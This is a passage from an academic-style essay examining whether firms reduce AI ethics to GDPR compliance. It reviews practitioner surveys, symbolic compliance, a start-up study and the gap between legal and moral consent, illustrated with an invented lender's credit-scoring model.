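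Privacy still leads, but by only three percentage points. Morley and colleagues found 41% for privacy and 7% for autonomy, but the two surveys asked different questions. Someone can be familiar with a principle that her company has never claimed to follow, so the figures do not show that practitioners have since broadened their view of ethics. In the 2021–22 survey by Khan and colleagues, respondents endorsed privacy slightly less often than transparency and accountability.

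The methods developers use to reduce risk are more informative than the words they recognise. The experienced respondents most often chose cleaning data to remove bias, monitoring the system's performance, and testing. Ethical and privacy impact assessments were among the least common choices. In the 2018 organisations, by contrast, all the technical measures concerned data protection. The questions again differed, but people who equated ethics with privacy seem unlikely to mention bias and performance first when asked how they reduce ethical risks.

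Baldwin and colleagues also found a correlation that resembles the proxy claim. Respondents who reported knowing more about AI governance initiatives, such as the EU's AI Act, also reported considering ethics more often. Each additional point of familiarity on a five-point scale was associated with an increase of about a third of a point on the scale for considering ethics. But knowing a law is different from complying with it, and both measures are self-reported, so respondents who rate themselves generously will score higher on both.

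Fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK, interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI*, were more critical. They thought that companies tend to do the bare minimum needed for legal compliance. A firm would behave this way if its managers equated ethics with data protection, or if they simply did not care about ethics. The interviewees saw this behaviour as a failing, so they do not appear to equate the two themselves.

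The interviewees' use of the word "compliance" makes their statements harder to interpret. They generally associated bias with compliance, and almost half said that compliance is a matter of degree, with different measures for different uses. Someone who uses the word this way may say "we comply" to mean that the firm has tested its model for bias, which the GDPR does not explicitly require. Some statements that seem to equate ethics with data protection may therefore mean only that a firm should meet all the standards it has been given, legal or otherwise.

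### Consent, explanation and lawful processing as a firm's ethics

Some individual practitioners answer questions about AI ethics in terms of data protection, and the clearest examples are in the written comments that Baldwin and colleagues collected. They asked people in quality assurance, who test software before release, how they make sure that AI systems follow ethical guidelines and avoid biased outputs. One reply mentioned neither ethics nor bias: "My first duty is to follow and use data security policies." However, none of these studies describes a firm that gives consent, explanation to clients and lawful processing as its complete account of AI ethics.

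A developer asked how they build ethical principles into code wrote that one should "ensure the legitimacy and compliance of the data source" and avoid violating users' privacy. Another developer, asked whether the company assesses ethics-related risks, described the security team's regular compliance checks. Like the lender's manager, both answered a question about ethics by talking about data protection or security, though they may well have more to say about ethics than fits in a comment box.

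Two other comments focus on data protection, but they were sensible answers to questions about privacy and so are not evidence that practitioners equate data protection with ethics. In one, a security and privacy specialist listed encryption, compliance with privacy regulations, transparency and user consent, which are almost exactly the duties that firms are said to mistake for ethics. The other said that the company follows the main recommendations of the GDPR.

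Consent appears most prominently in *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), whose participants discussed using ChatGPT to manage privacy on household devices. They wanted the tool to obey laws such as the GDPR and to get explicit consent before making decisions about their privacy. Although the study was about privacy, they also worried about unfairness and bias. The participants included users, designers and regulators, so their answers concern what people expect from an AI tool, not what firms see as their own obligations.

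Interviewees in *Trust and Transparency in AI* describe a narrow role for explanation. Some valued it because it helped senior managers trust a model, and one because it let a client ask for changes. Another said their company could explain its models internally but did not share the explanations with the platform's users. If the vendor of the credit-scoring model worked this way, the lender's executives would understand the scores better than the applicants being scored.

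A privacy-law expert told Addis and Kutar that organisations using AI to innovate were not thinking carefully about their lawful bases for processing data. The expert also warned against relying on consent alone, since people can withdraw it. A firm that has never worked out the legal grounds on which it may process data cannot have made lawful processing the core of its ethics, even if it publicly claims to have done so.

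### Bias as a rival to privacy

When practitioners define ethical AI in their own words, many talk about bias. The six people whom Morley and colleagues interviewed repeatedly described it as "AI that isn't biased", although survey respondents in the same study had put privacy and security at the top. Morley and colleagues attribute the interviewees' focus on bias to media coverage of discriminatory algorithms. The method probably also contributed, because a list of principles reminds people of privacy, while in an open conversation they mention whatever has been in the news.

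The specialists in Addis and Kutar's earlier paper said that organisations usually discuss fairness as a problem of biased data. Twelve of the fifteen professionals in *Trust and Transparency in AI* raised the risk of embedded bias, and most of the fifteen understood fairness only in terms of measurable bias. Racial bias came up repeatedly in Winecoff and Watkins's interviews with entrepreneurs. Three of the entrepreneurs had designed their algorithms to work equally well for different demographic groups, but two considered race irrelevant to their models, and two thought bias was a priority only in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and finance.

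The GDPR states no test of group fairness. An engineer who takes ethical AI to mean unbiased AI therefore believes that firms owe people something the regulation does not spell out, so she does not equate ethics with GDPR compliance. Views like hers seriously weaken the claim that practitioners reduce ethics to the GDPR.

She may still be making a similar mistake. Suppose the lender that exploits desperate borrowers uses a model that is equally accurate for women and men. Neither a bias test nor a data security audit would find anything wrong. A firm that relies on either check has replaced a broad question about how it treats people with a narrower one that its engineers can answer. The evidence that firms tend to do this is better than the evidence that the narrower question is always about data protection.

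### Who took part

The findings of two recent interview studies depend heavily on the choice of participants and topic. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) reports interviews with AI developers in Europe about privacy risks. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) covers data quality under the GDPR and the AI Act, and its interviewees include data scientists at large banks and compliance staff in auditing. Both studies are useful sources on the daily work of data protection, but they cannot show whether practitioners think about it more than about other ethical issues, because the researchers had already chosen the subject.

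The other studies have less obvious filters.

| Study | How the researchers found participants | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Morley and colleagues | Shared a survey link on social media and mailing lists, and chose the six interviewees | More people with an interest in AI ethics |
| Stahl and colleagues | Approached organisations in fields where they expected ethical issues | Organisations that did not care about ethics could decline |
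| Addis and Kutar | Chose specialists, most of whom advised organisations | Second-hand accounts of what firms think |
| Winecoff and Watkins | Posted in online groups, wrote to start-ups and used their own contacts | Founders with a reason to present their companies well |
| *Trust and Transparency in AI* | Used the research team's professional networks | People who resemble the researchers' acquaintances |
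| Baldwin and colleagues | Paid members of a survey panel and held a raffle for users of online forums | A wider range of people, whose jobs are hard to verify |

Most of these filters should favour people who take ethics seriously. If so, the studies understate how many firms stop at compliance, since a manager who thinks the ethical question is settled has little reason to spend an hour discussing it. Participants also tend to describe themselves favourably. *We are not Future-ready* acknowledges this problem and suggests that sending out the questions in advance may have made it worse. Anonymity can help. One anonymous AI researcher admitted to Baldwin and colleagues to lying in the ethics statements of papers, repeating the same two sentences about the work posing no risk.

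Apart from the American start-ups and the worldwide survey, the practitioner studies drew on people in Europe, where the GDPR has made data protection part of everyday work. Privacy may therefore come to mind first there, even if Europeans have the same ethical views as everyone else. Baldwin and colleagues found that European developers were on average the least familiar with every principle except privacy, on which they matched the North Americans. But the overall difference between regions was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

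A more striking regional contrast appears among requirements analysts, who specify what a system has to do. Eight of nine in Europe (88.9%) and ten of fifteen in North America (66.7%) gave priority to data protection. Among the eight analysts elsewhere, it ranked third, behind democracy and the rule of law, and behind the prevention of harm. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that existing laws such as the GDPR may explain the difference, which is plausible, but the groups are very small. Five of the nine Europeans also gave priority to transparency, so at least four of them chose both.

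A larger sample would not remove the main uncertainty, because a thousand people ticking "privacy" would fit the identity claim and the floor claim equally well. Researchers could get better evidence by first asking practitioners, without offering a list, what their firm owes the people its AI affects. They could then describe the compliant lender that exploits desperate borrowers and ask whether the lender has done anything wrong, which anyone who holds the identity claim would have to deny.

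## What a compliance focus does to ethical work inside firms

A firm that deals with the GDPR first may run out of money, staff or patience before it reaches any other ethical question. But compliance could also help the firm address those questions, because it can use the privacy staff it has hired and the reviews it has set up for new systems.

The lender's only privacy officer might spend all her time answering access requests and updating records. She may also be the one employee who knows which data go into the credit-scoring model, and so the first to notice that it penalises people for living in a poor district.

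### Why data protection comes first

Firms report reasons for starting with data protection other than the obvious one of avoiding fines. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (2025), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covers how organisations manage privacy, AI and other digital risks. More than 600 people answered its survey, and the top motives were reputation (87%), consumer expectations (79%) and technological risk (62%). Concern about fines may still explain some of these answers, since a fine for misusing customers' data also damages a firm's reputation.

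Legal duties also protect jobs. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 US-based professionals who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Several of them lost their jobs before the study or after the interview, and one said that an ethics team's work "can be wiped out overnight". A company can dissolve its ethics team without breaking any law, but if the GDPR applies to it, it still needs someone to answer access requests.

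Privacy teams also have budgets, though many consider them too small. IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* put the average at about $1.75 million. Security MEA's *AI Is Reshaping Data Privacy and Governance Priorities* reports that 38% of organisations surveyed by the technology company Cisco had spent at least $5 million on privacy in the past year, up from 14% in 2024. But the professional body ISACA surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for a report published in January 2026, and 43% called their privacy budget underfunded, while half expected it to shrink within a year. The surveys had different samples, and a budget can grow more slowly than the work it has to cover.

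Managers have given privacy professionals more work. In IAPP's 2024 report, 81% of them had taken on responsibilities beyond privacy, and 55% were responsible for AI governance, the rules and checks by which an organisation controls its use of AI. In IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), respondents most often named privacy and "legal and compliance" as the department with primary responsibility for AI governance, at 22% each, followed by IT at 17%. "Ethics and compliance" was named by 6%. These answers come from a survey of more than 670 people in spring 2024, and an association of privacy professionals probably reaches more firms with strong privacy teams than a random sample would.

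Where privacy teams led, 67% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the AI Act, significantly more than elsewhere. This confidence is about complying with another law, so it is weak evidence of what these teams do when no law applies.

Compliance also produces documents that a firm can show to clients. The vendor of the credit-scoring model can send the lender a security certificate or a completed impact assessment, but it has no comparable proof that it cares what happens to borrowers. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 companies about privacy in consumer AI products. Nine gave business reasons for working on privacy, such as answering clients' concerns or standing out from competitors.

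### How well firms follow the GDPR

Compliance most plausibly crowds out ethical work if firms put real effort into it, and some put in little at first. For *Data protection and tech startups* (2021), Norval, Janssen and colleagues interviewed representatives of 15 British start-ups between December 2017 and May 2018, just before the GDPR applied. Some planned to wait and see whether authorities enforced it, expecting them to go after larger companies. Norval and colleagues also cite a 2018 Deloitte survey in which 62% of respondents were initially aiming for a "risk-based, defensible" level of compliance. That suggests a position they could justify if challenged, which may fall well short of full compliance.

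Later evidence is hard to combine. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, reviewed empirical research on EU data-protection law from 1995 to March 2022 and found it scattered and uncoordinated. They also criticise official evaluations for relying on partial figures or on people's perceptions, such as public awareness of the law. Even a reliable compliance rate, given as a single percentage, would hide which obligations a firm meets and which it breaks. The lender might answer every access request on time and still keep applicants' data for years longer than it should.

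The 25 European developers interviewed for *We are not Future-ready* in the summer of 2024 knew about many techniques for reducing AI's privacy risks, but reported little use of them apart from a few such as anonymisation. Their employers may still have complied with the GDPR, which requires "appropriate" measures and leaves the choice of technique largely to the firm. But this gap between knowledge and practice, six years after the GDPR began to apply, is some evidence against the view that compliance builds capacity.

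### When "it's compliant" ends the discussion

Of the 35 practitioners Lee and colleagues interviewed, 19 named compliance as a motive for their privacy work, and five mentioned a personal wish to build socially responsible AI. One engineer said of the work, "we don't do it by choice". Without the legal requirement, some of these teams would probably have done less. A software engineer on another product said the team would not consider privacy until it knew users had a positive experience.

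Rigid compliance requirements also prevented six of the 35 practitioners from going further. When a lead designer argued for more privacy in product meetings, colleagues resisted because the product was already compliant. A technical lead said his team followed legal and customer requirements and did not impose further rules on itself in grey areas. Five practitioners did not consider privacy in their own work because another team was responsible for it.

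These interviews are better evidence that compliance can become a ceiling than that it crowds out other work. To show crowding out, researchers would need evidence that the designer's colleagues would have done more for privacy if the law had demanded less. It seems at least as likely that they would have done less. A legal requirement can raise a team's effort from nothing to the minimum and then give the team a reason to stop there, so it can improve privacy while still making it harder for the designer to go further.

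Practitioners also complained less often about rigid compliance than about the extra engineering that privacy requires, which nineteen of them mentioned. Seven said that career incentives worked against privacy, for instance because careful people finish less work and are promoted more slowly. These counts are only a rough guide, since practitioners who did not mention an obstacle may still have faced it. Lee and colleagues asked only about privacy, so their study cannot show how compliance affects work on discrimination or exploitation.

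Ahlawat and colleagues cover more of AI ethics, and their evidence that compliance crowds out other ethical work is more direct. A few participants were frustrated that much of their team's work had moved to legal compliance, leaving explainability and users' control over AI systems short of resources. One had worked on transparency and explainability before the shift and thought the team was now doing right by the company and the regulator but not by the people who would use its products.

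Another participant, a product manager working on fairness, said that when a fairness measure would seriously harm the product and the company faces no legal risk in the near future, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version a company can release. The ethical work that survives is required by law, improves the product for many users, or has become urgent because of a public scandal.

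Some companies had whole teams documenting their models or reducing unfairness in how they deliver advertisements, because laws other than data-protection law required it. A focus on compliance therefore steers ethical work towards whatever the law covers. If a firm's main legal worry is the GDPR, its ethical work will lean towards personal data, whereas a strong discrimination law would move some of the same staff towards work on fairness.

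### Symbolic compliance

Compliance can also leave a firm's conduct almost unchanged. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of how this happens in employment discrimination law, and the legal scholar Ari Waldman has applied it to privacy. As Ahlawat and colleagues recount it, the process has several steps:

1. Legislators pass a law with ambiguous terms and many rules about procedure. The GDPR, for instance, allows processing for a firm's "legitimate interests" but says little about what these are.
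2. The firm's own lawyers, consultants and compliance staff are the first to decide what the law means in practice, and they have a reason to choose an interpretation that suits their employer.
3. They set up visible signs of compliance, such as privacy policies, records and review procedures, which may do little for the people whose data the firm uses.
4. Regulators and judges start to treat these signs as evidence. A judge may at first merely mention that a firm has a review procedure, later count it as relevant to whether the firm complied, and finally accept it as compliance.
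5. The firms' interpretation has now become part of the law.

Suppose the lender sets up a committee that must approve every new use of applicants' data. If the committee never meets, the lender isn't following its own policy. If it meets every month and approves everything, the lender is following the policy, but the meetings don't protect anyone. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies, calls both gaps "decoupling". The second is harder to detect from outside because the records show the committee meeting as required. It is also more likely where results are difficult to measure, as they often are in ethics.

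Symbolic compliance crowds out ethical work by giving managers an answer to employees' concerns, not by using up the budget, since it is cheap. An employee who worries that their firm, a lender, is exploiting desperate borrowers will be told that the committee has approved the model.

The fourth step is the most doubtful for the GDPR. Article 5 sets substantive requirements, such as fairness and data minimisation, and an authority can find that a firm has breached them however many procedures it has. Google has plenty of privacy lawyers and procedures, but the Irish authority still fined it over location data.

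Procedures that begin as a formality can also come to influence decisions. At some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, ethics staff had to beg product teams to take part in a voluntary review before release. The review later became compulsory with senior management's support, and some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. The lender's committee could start to protect people without any change to its rules if it gained one member willing to refuse an application.

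### How compliance could build capacity

The same compulsory review shows how an ethical procedure can develop from a legal one. One participant described it as another step in the release process, alongside the existing reviews of privacy, accessibility and security. IAPP also found that organisations that base AI governance on their privacy programme often add questions about AI to the assessments they already carry out. The lender could add a question about whether the model refuses some groups more often than others. The question is easy to add, but answering it requires someone who can analyse the model's decisions, which a privacy lawyer may not be able to do.

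Assigning the work to a privacy team does not create the missing skills. ITPro's *AI is "forcing a fundamental shift" in data privacy and governance* reports that three quarters of organisations in Cisco's survey had a dedicated AI governance body, but only 12% considered it mature. Cisco's *2026 Data and Privacy Benchmark Study* (2026) concludes that organisations are not fully prepared for the new duties they are taking on, including AI ethics.

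Good procedures can help people without specialist training. In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that guides AI practitioners through a privacy impact assessment. Twenty-four people who were not privacy experts used either a plain template or a version with suggestions from a language model. Thirteen independent experts judged the resulting assessments to be high quality, and those made with the language model were better. Nobody worked without the tool, so it is unclear how much the template itself contributed. It is also unclear whether learning to look for privacy risks makes people better at noticing other ways of wronging someone.

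Legal staff can also bring authority. A participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". An ethics team that works closely with a lawyer may win arguments it would otherwise lose, as long as it can connect its concern to a law.

### The survey of AI start-ups

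The best-known figures in favour of capacity building come from Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*. They contacted about 3,800 AI start-ups worldwide in early 2021 and received 225 responses (6%). Their main analysis covers 160 firms, of which 58% had a set of ethical AI principles. About 63% of the firms had GDPR experience, meaning they had created a post for GDPR compliance, moved resources to it, or deleted data because of the GDPR.

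The table compares firms with and without this experience, after adjusting for differences such as size and location. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Share of the 160 firms | Difference with GDPR experience (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has ethical AI principles | 58% | +24 | 8 to 40 |
| Stopped using some training data because of its principles | 21% | +18 | 7 to 30 |
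| Turned down business because of its principles | 23% | +8 | −5 to 21 |
| Dismissed an employee for not following its principles | 7% | +5 | −2 to 12 |
| Offered training on unconscious bias | 27% | +14 | 0 to 28 |
| Considered diversity when choosing training data | 46% | +12 | −4 to 28 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper's abstract gives turning down business as an example of the costly steps that firms with GDPR experience were more likely to take, but for these firms the difference in turning down business could easily be due to chance. Firms that shared data with large technology companies were significantly more likely to turn down business, by 23 points.

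Two problems weaken the result on training data. First, deleting a dataset to comply with the GDPR is enough for a start-up to count as having GDPR experience. If the start-up also regarded the deletion as following its AI principles, the same decision counts as both GDPR experience and dropping data on principle. Second, the question about dropping data was meant only for firms that had principles. About 35% of those firms had dropped data, so a 24-point lead in having principles would by itself produce a lead of eight or nine points in dropping data, nearly half of the reported 18-point lead.

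Bessen and colleagues do not say that GDPR experience caused firms to adopt principles, and there are other explanations. A conscientious founder might both take the GDPR seriously and write down some principles. Firms that handle medical records have more reason than most to do both. Larger firms were more likely to have principles and can more easily spare someone for compliance. The analysis adjusts for size only by separating firms with fewer than 11 employees from the rest. Having principles could also lead firms to put more resources into the GDPR. And with a 6% response rate, the sample may consist largely of firms that were unusually willing to answer questions about ethics, even though the researchers corrected for differences in age and location between respondents and non-respondents.

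A regional comparison gives no further support for capacity building. Firms in Europe, where the GDPR is hardest to avoid, were about as likely to have ethical principles (58%) as firms in North America (61%). This is only weak evidence against capacity building, because many American start-ups also follow the GDPR.

### What an outsider can infer

The proxy claim could still be true under most of these alternative explanations, because compliance can be evidence of ethical behaviour without causing it. If having conscientious founders leads a firm both to protect data and to treat customers well, an outsider can take good data protection as a sign that the firm treats its customers well.

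In the start-up figures, about 67% of firms with GDPR experience had AI principles, compared with about 43% of those without it and 58% overall. An investor who knows nothing else about a start-up should therefore think it more likely to have principles if it has GDPR experience, and less likely if it doesn't. This supports the proxy claim, but the figures measure whether firms had moved staff to GDPR work and had principles, not whether they complied with the GDPR or treated people well. Only slightly more than half of the start-ups with principles had ever taken a costly step because of them.

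Symbolic compliance does more to undermine the claim that compliance is a proxy for ethical conduct. If any firm can buy the policies and records that authorities expect, decent and exploitative lenders will both have them, and these documents will no longer help anyone tell the two apart. An outsider would learn more by asking what the lender has given up for its applicants when no law required it.

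### An experiment with inspections

Researchers could test the two accounts by varying the pressure on firms to comply. For example, a supervisory authority could randomly choose half of 800 lenders that use credit-scoring models and tell them that it will inspect their data protection within a year. Random selection would make the two groups similar on average in size, wealth and how much their managers care about ethics. If the groups later differed in their wider ethical work, the pressure to comply would be the likely cause.

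Assessors who did not know which lenders faced inspection would visit both groups before the announcement, a year after it and again two years later. They would record how much time staff spent on ethical problems outside data protection, and whether the lender had fixed any, for example by no longer charging desperate borrowers the highest rate they would accept. Lenders facing inspection should do less of this work than the others if compliance crowds it out, and more if compliance builds capacity for it. The later visit matters because preparing for an inspection could take up the first year and benefit other ethical work only afterwards.

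With 400 lenders in each group, the researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share that had fixed such a problem. They would learn the effect of extra pressure on firms already subject to the GDPR, but not what these firms would do without the regulation. If an amendment freed firms below a certain number of employees from some GDPR duties, researchers could get evidence on that by comparing firms just below the threshold with firms just above it, which should otherwise be much alike.

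## Consent in law and in ethics

Consent is the part of the GDPR that most resembles an ethical idea. In law and in ethics, a person's agreement can make it acceptable to do something that would otherwise violate their rights. But the conditions for valid consent differ between law and ethics, so a firm with legally valid consent may still lack moral permission.

### The legal test

Article 4(11) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and Article 7 adds that people must be able to withdraw it. The European Data Protection Board explains these conditions, mostly through examples, in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020):

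- Freely given: people can refuse without suffering for it. If a bank asks customers to let third parties use their payment details for marketing, and closes the accounts of those who refuse, the others have not consented freely.
- Specific: consent covers only the stated purpose. A television network that has consent to recommend films based on viewing habits needs new consent before letting other companies use those habits to target advertising.
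- Informed: people know at least who the controller is, which data it wants, what for, and that they can change their minds.
- Unambiguous: people do something to show that they agree. Silence, scrolling and pre-ticked boxes do not count.
- Withdrawable: withdrawing is as easy as consenting. A festival breaks this rule if ticket buyers consent to marketing online but have to phone a call centre in office hours to withdraw.

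Article 7 also requires the controller to be able to prove that people consented.

Consent is only one of the GDPR's six lawful bases, though people often assume that compliance mainly means obtaining it. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, advises firms in *Conditions for Valid Consent* not to regard it as the best or default choice. The European Data Protection Board considers it the wrong basis when the processing is necessary for a contract with the person, and usually unsuitable for employers and public authorities. Lenders, employers and welfare offices that score people with AI will therefore often rely on another basis, and developers who train models on public web pages will often rely on their legitimate interests. An applicant who signs a loan agreement accepts a contract but does not thereby consent to the lender's use of her data.

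### What consent does in ethics

In ethics, consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong someone. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) calls this effect "moral magic", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Heidi Hurd. For example, a dinner guest would be trespassing without the host's consent.

Much of the theory of consent comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent requires the capacity to make the decision, adequate information and voluntariness. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, describe it as autonomous authorisation, meaning that a person intentionally authorises something, understands it and is not controlled by others. They distinguish this from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. A patient who signs a hospital's form without understanding it may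 have satisfied the rules but not authorised the operation in the moral sense.

The table compares consent in the moral sense with consent under the GDPR.

| Condition | Moral consent | GDPR consent |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The person is capable of making this decision | Special rules for children online, but no general test for adults |
| Understanding | The person grasps what they are agreeing to | The controller provides certain facts in plain language |
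| Voluntariness | Nobody coerces the person | The same, and normally no penalty for refusing a use of data that the service does not need |
| Expression | Words, a gesture or, where there is a convention, silence | A clear affirmative act that the controller can prove |
| Withdrawal | Usually possible, though people can sometimes bind themselves | Always possible, and as easy as consenting |

The law requires less than ethics does on understanding. The lender has to inform applicants clearly but does not have to check that they have understood. Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough in ethics too, since a patient who ignores a clear explanation can hardly blame the doctor. If they are right, the gap between law and ethics is small, provided that the opportunity is real.

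Data-protection law has a stricter standard than ethics for how people express consent. A patient who sees the needle and holds out an arm has morally consented to a blood test, but scrolling through a website does not count as legal consent. The stricter rule makes sense online because a website operator, unlike a nurse, cannot see whether someone looks confused.

### "They consented, so it is ethical"

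Suppose the lender invites applicants to share their supermarket loyalty-card records, which the credit-scoring model can use alongside their income and debts. Applicants who decline get a score without them. A manager who thinks that consent settles the ethical question could argue as follows:

1. The applicants agreed to the use of their shopping records.
2. They were competent, understood what they were agreeing to, and were free to refuse.
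3. Using people's data with their valid consent does not wrong them.
4. The use wrongs nobody else.
5. It is therefore ethical.

If the lender hid the request for consent in the loan terms, the applicants' signatures show that they wanted a loan, but not that they agreed to the request. The GDPR already prohibits hiding the request this way, so a compliant lender can usually defend the claim that people agreed.

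The claim that valid consent prevents any wrong is harder to defend, because people consent to an act under a particular description. An applicant who agrees to let the lender use her shopping records to estimate whether she will repay has not agreed to let it work out from them how desperate she is.

Suppose the lender tells her about that too, and she accepts because she needs the money. Philosophers disagree about whether having no decent alternative makes consent involuntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a good reason to doubt that it does. If it did, doctors could not give a dying patient an unpleasant drug that was her only hope. The applicant's consent may therefore be voluntary, in which case she can no longer object that the lender used her records without permission, but she can still object that it took advantage of her. The GDPR also limits what consent can justify. According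 to the Board's guidelines, consent does not legitimise data collection that is unnecessary for its purpose and fundamentally unfair.

### How people respond to consent requests

The studies that Solove collects suggest that people often don't read or understand what they agree to. In one, only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found that making people click "I agree" next to the terms increased readership by just 1%. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed people privacy notices of varying simplicity and found that simpler wording had essentially no effect on how well people understood the notices or how much they were willing to disclose.

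Defaults can make many people appear to consent. A 1999 US law gave bank customers the right to opt out of some data sharing, and in one survey only 0.5% had used it. The other 99.5% count as having agreed. Some of them probably didn't mind, but it is hard to believe that all of them would have ticked a box to opt in. The GDPR improves on this by not accepting silence as consent.

In an experiment by Stefan Korff and Rainer Böhme, participants who were given more privacy options felt more regret and were less satisfied with their choices. Yet the Board wants a separate opt-in for each purpose, because people cannot accept only one of five purposes when a single button covers them all.

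In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% wrongly thought that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects about users confidential. Someone who believes this and clicks "accept" without reading the policy may think the company is promising to protect her data.

Much of this evidence is American, some of it concerns software licences, and several of the studies are older than the GDPR. But Solove also cites a comparison of privacy notices from before and after the GDPR took effect, which found "scant" improvement in readability.

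### Solove on managing one's own privacy

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) argues that the law relies too heavily on privacy self-management, his term for leaving individuals to weigh the costs and benefits of each use of their data. Better notices would not solve this problem, because people would still have too many decisions to make. A 2008 study estimated that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year, or five working weeks. The average notice was then 2,514 words long. By 2018, the policies of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words.

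Even people who read every privacy notice would need to know how well each company protects the data, whom it shares them with, and what its algorithms can infer before they could judge the risk. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, still doesn't know whether he should use a smart doorbell.

The harms also build up across decisions. A woman might sensibly let a shop record her purchases for a 10% discount, let a weather app use her location, and let her phone track her sleep. None of this data reveals on its own that she is pregnant, but a company that combined it might be able to tell, and she never had the chance to decide whether to allow that.

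Stricter consent rules can make the problem worse, because people give each request less attention when there are more of them. The Board acknowledges this "click fatigue" and leaves it to controllers to address. It mentions browser settings as one possibility, but Solove points out that an earlier attempt, the Do Not Track setting, became irrelevant.

Solove wants to keep consent, because a government that decided every use of data for people would have to control far too much of their lives. He proposes "murky consent", which would give a company only a weak licence to use data. The company would have to ask appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and avoid unreasonable risks. A lender could adopt these duties without waiting for a law to require them.

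His argument is about the mass of everyday requests. It leaves open whether a patient can consent when a hospital asks her once, and carefully, about a single study. The lender's request for shopping records falls in between. Applicants make a single decision with a lot at stake, but they make it while thinking about the loan, and it concerns a model that the lender's own staff may not understand.

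### Inferences about people who did not consent

Even perfectly informed and voluntary consent can affect people who never gave it. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is the US retailer Target, which studied the purchases of the few customers who had joined its baby-shower registry. It found shopping habits typical of pregnancy, then looked for the same habits in the records of other customers, who had told it nothing about being pregnant.

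An invented example shows how a few people's answers can reveal information about many others. A budgeting app has 100,000 users and a record of everything they buy. It asks whether they have diabetes, and 5% answer, with full understanding and freedom to refuse. Among them, a certain pattern of food purchases is much more common in people with diabetes. The app then looks for this pattern among the other 95%, who are assumed to resemble those who answered.

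| | With diabetes | Without diabetes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who answered | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Those among them with the pattern | 400 (80%) | 450 (10%) | 850 |
| Users who did not answer | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| Those among them whom the model flags | 7,600 | 8,550 | 16,150 |

Before using the model, the app could estimate only that each silent user had a 10% chance of having diabetes. With the model, the estimate rises to 47% for flagged users (7,600 out of 16,150) and falls to about 2% for the rest. The model correctly identifies 7,600 people who never disclosed their condition, about fifteen times as many as the 500 who did. It also flags 8,550 people who don't have diabetes. If the app sold these predictions to the lender, both groups might pay more for a loan.

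No single user can prevent this by refusing to answer. Even if half of the 5,000 had refused, the app could still have estimated how common the pattern is among people with diabetes. The margin of error would have grown only from about 3.5 to 5 percentage points. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue more generally that the closer the people who consent come to being a representative sample, the less difference anyone else's refusal makes.

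Hiding the identities of the 5,000 would not help either. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of an analysis. But as *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) explains, an algorithm that reveals little about any individual in this sense can still reveal a lot about the dataset as a whole. It could therefore still reveal the link between food purchases and diabetes.

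*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) cites medical researchers who predicted conditions including depression and diabetes from people's Facebook activity. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) found that a social-network user's sexual orientation becomes easier to predict as the user's network grows and its members share more about themselves.

Mühlhoff argues that such predictions violate predictive privacy, a distinct kind of privacy that is breached when others predict personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction does not have to be correct. A user whom the app wrongly flags as diabetic has the same complaint as one it flags correctly, because in both cases the lender is judging an individual from facts about a population. Mühlhoff also criticises the GDPR for leaving anonymised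 data, and the models firms derive from them, largely unrestricted. The regulation applies once the lender uses a model on an identifiable applicant, but she is unlikely to object to a prediction she does not know about.

Mühlhoff's definition leaves room for learning about some people from others, which is common and often good. Doctors treat patients using what they learned from trial volunteers, and any credit score depends on how earlier borrowers behaved. An applicant suffers no violation if she knows that the lender will score her and wants it to, but the definition does cover a lender that secretly infers from her groceries that she has diabetes. In either case, the manager cannot use the consent of the people who supplied the data to show that nobody else is wronged.

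### An employee and a monitoring device

The lender asks its call-centre staff to wear a wristband that measures their heart rate, to detect stress. It promises that nobody will suffer for refusing. In a team of twenty, eighteen agree.

The Board thinks that employees can consent freely only in exceptional circumstances, when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. It gives the example of a film crew working in an office, where the employer offers equivalent desks elsewhere to anyone who does not want to be filmed. The wristband case is different because the two employees who refuse will stand out every day to the manager who decides on their promotion. Medical ethics supports the Board's caution. A patient whose doctor invites him to join her study may fear worse care if he declines, and many ethicists doubt that his consent is voluntary even if she never meant to frighten him.

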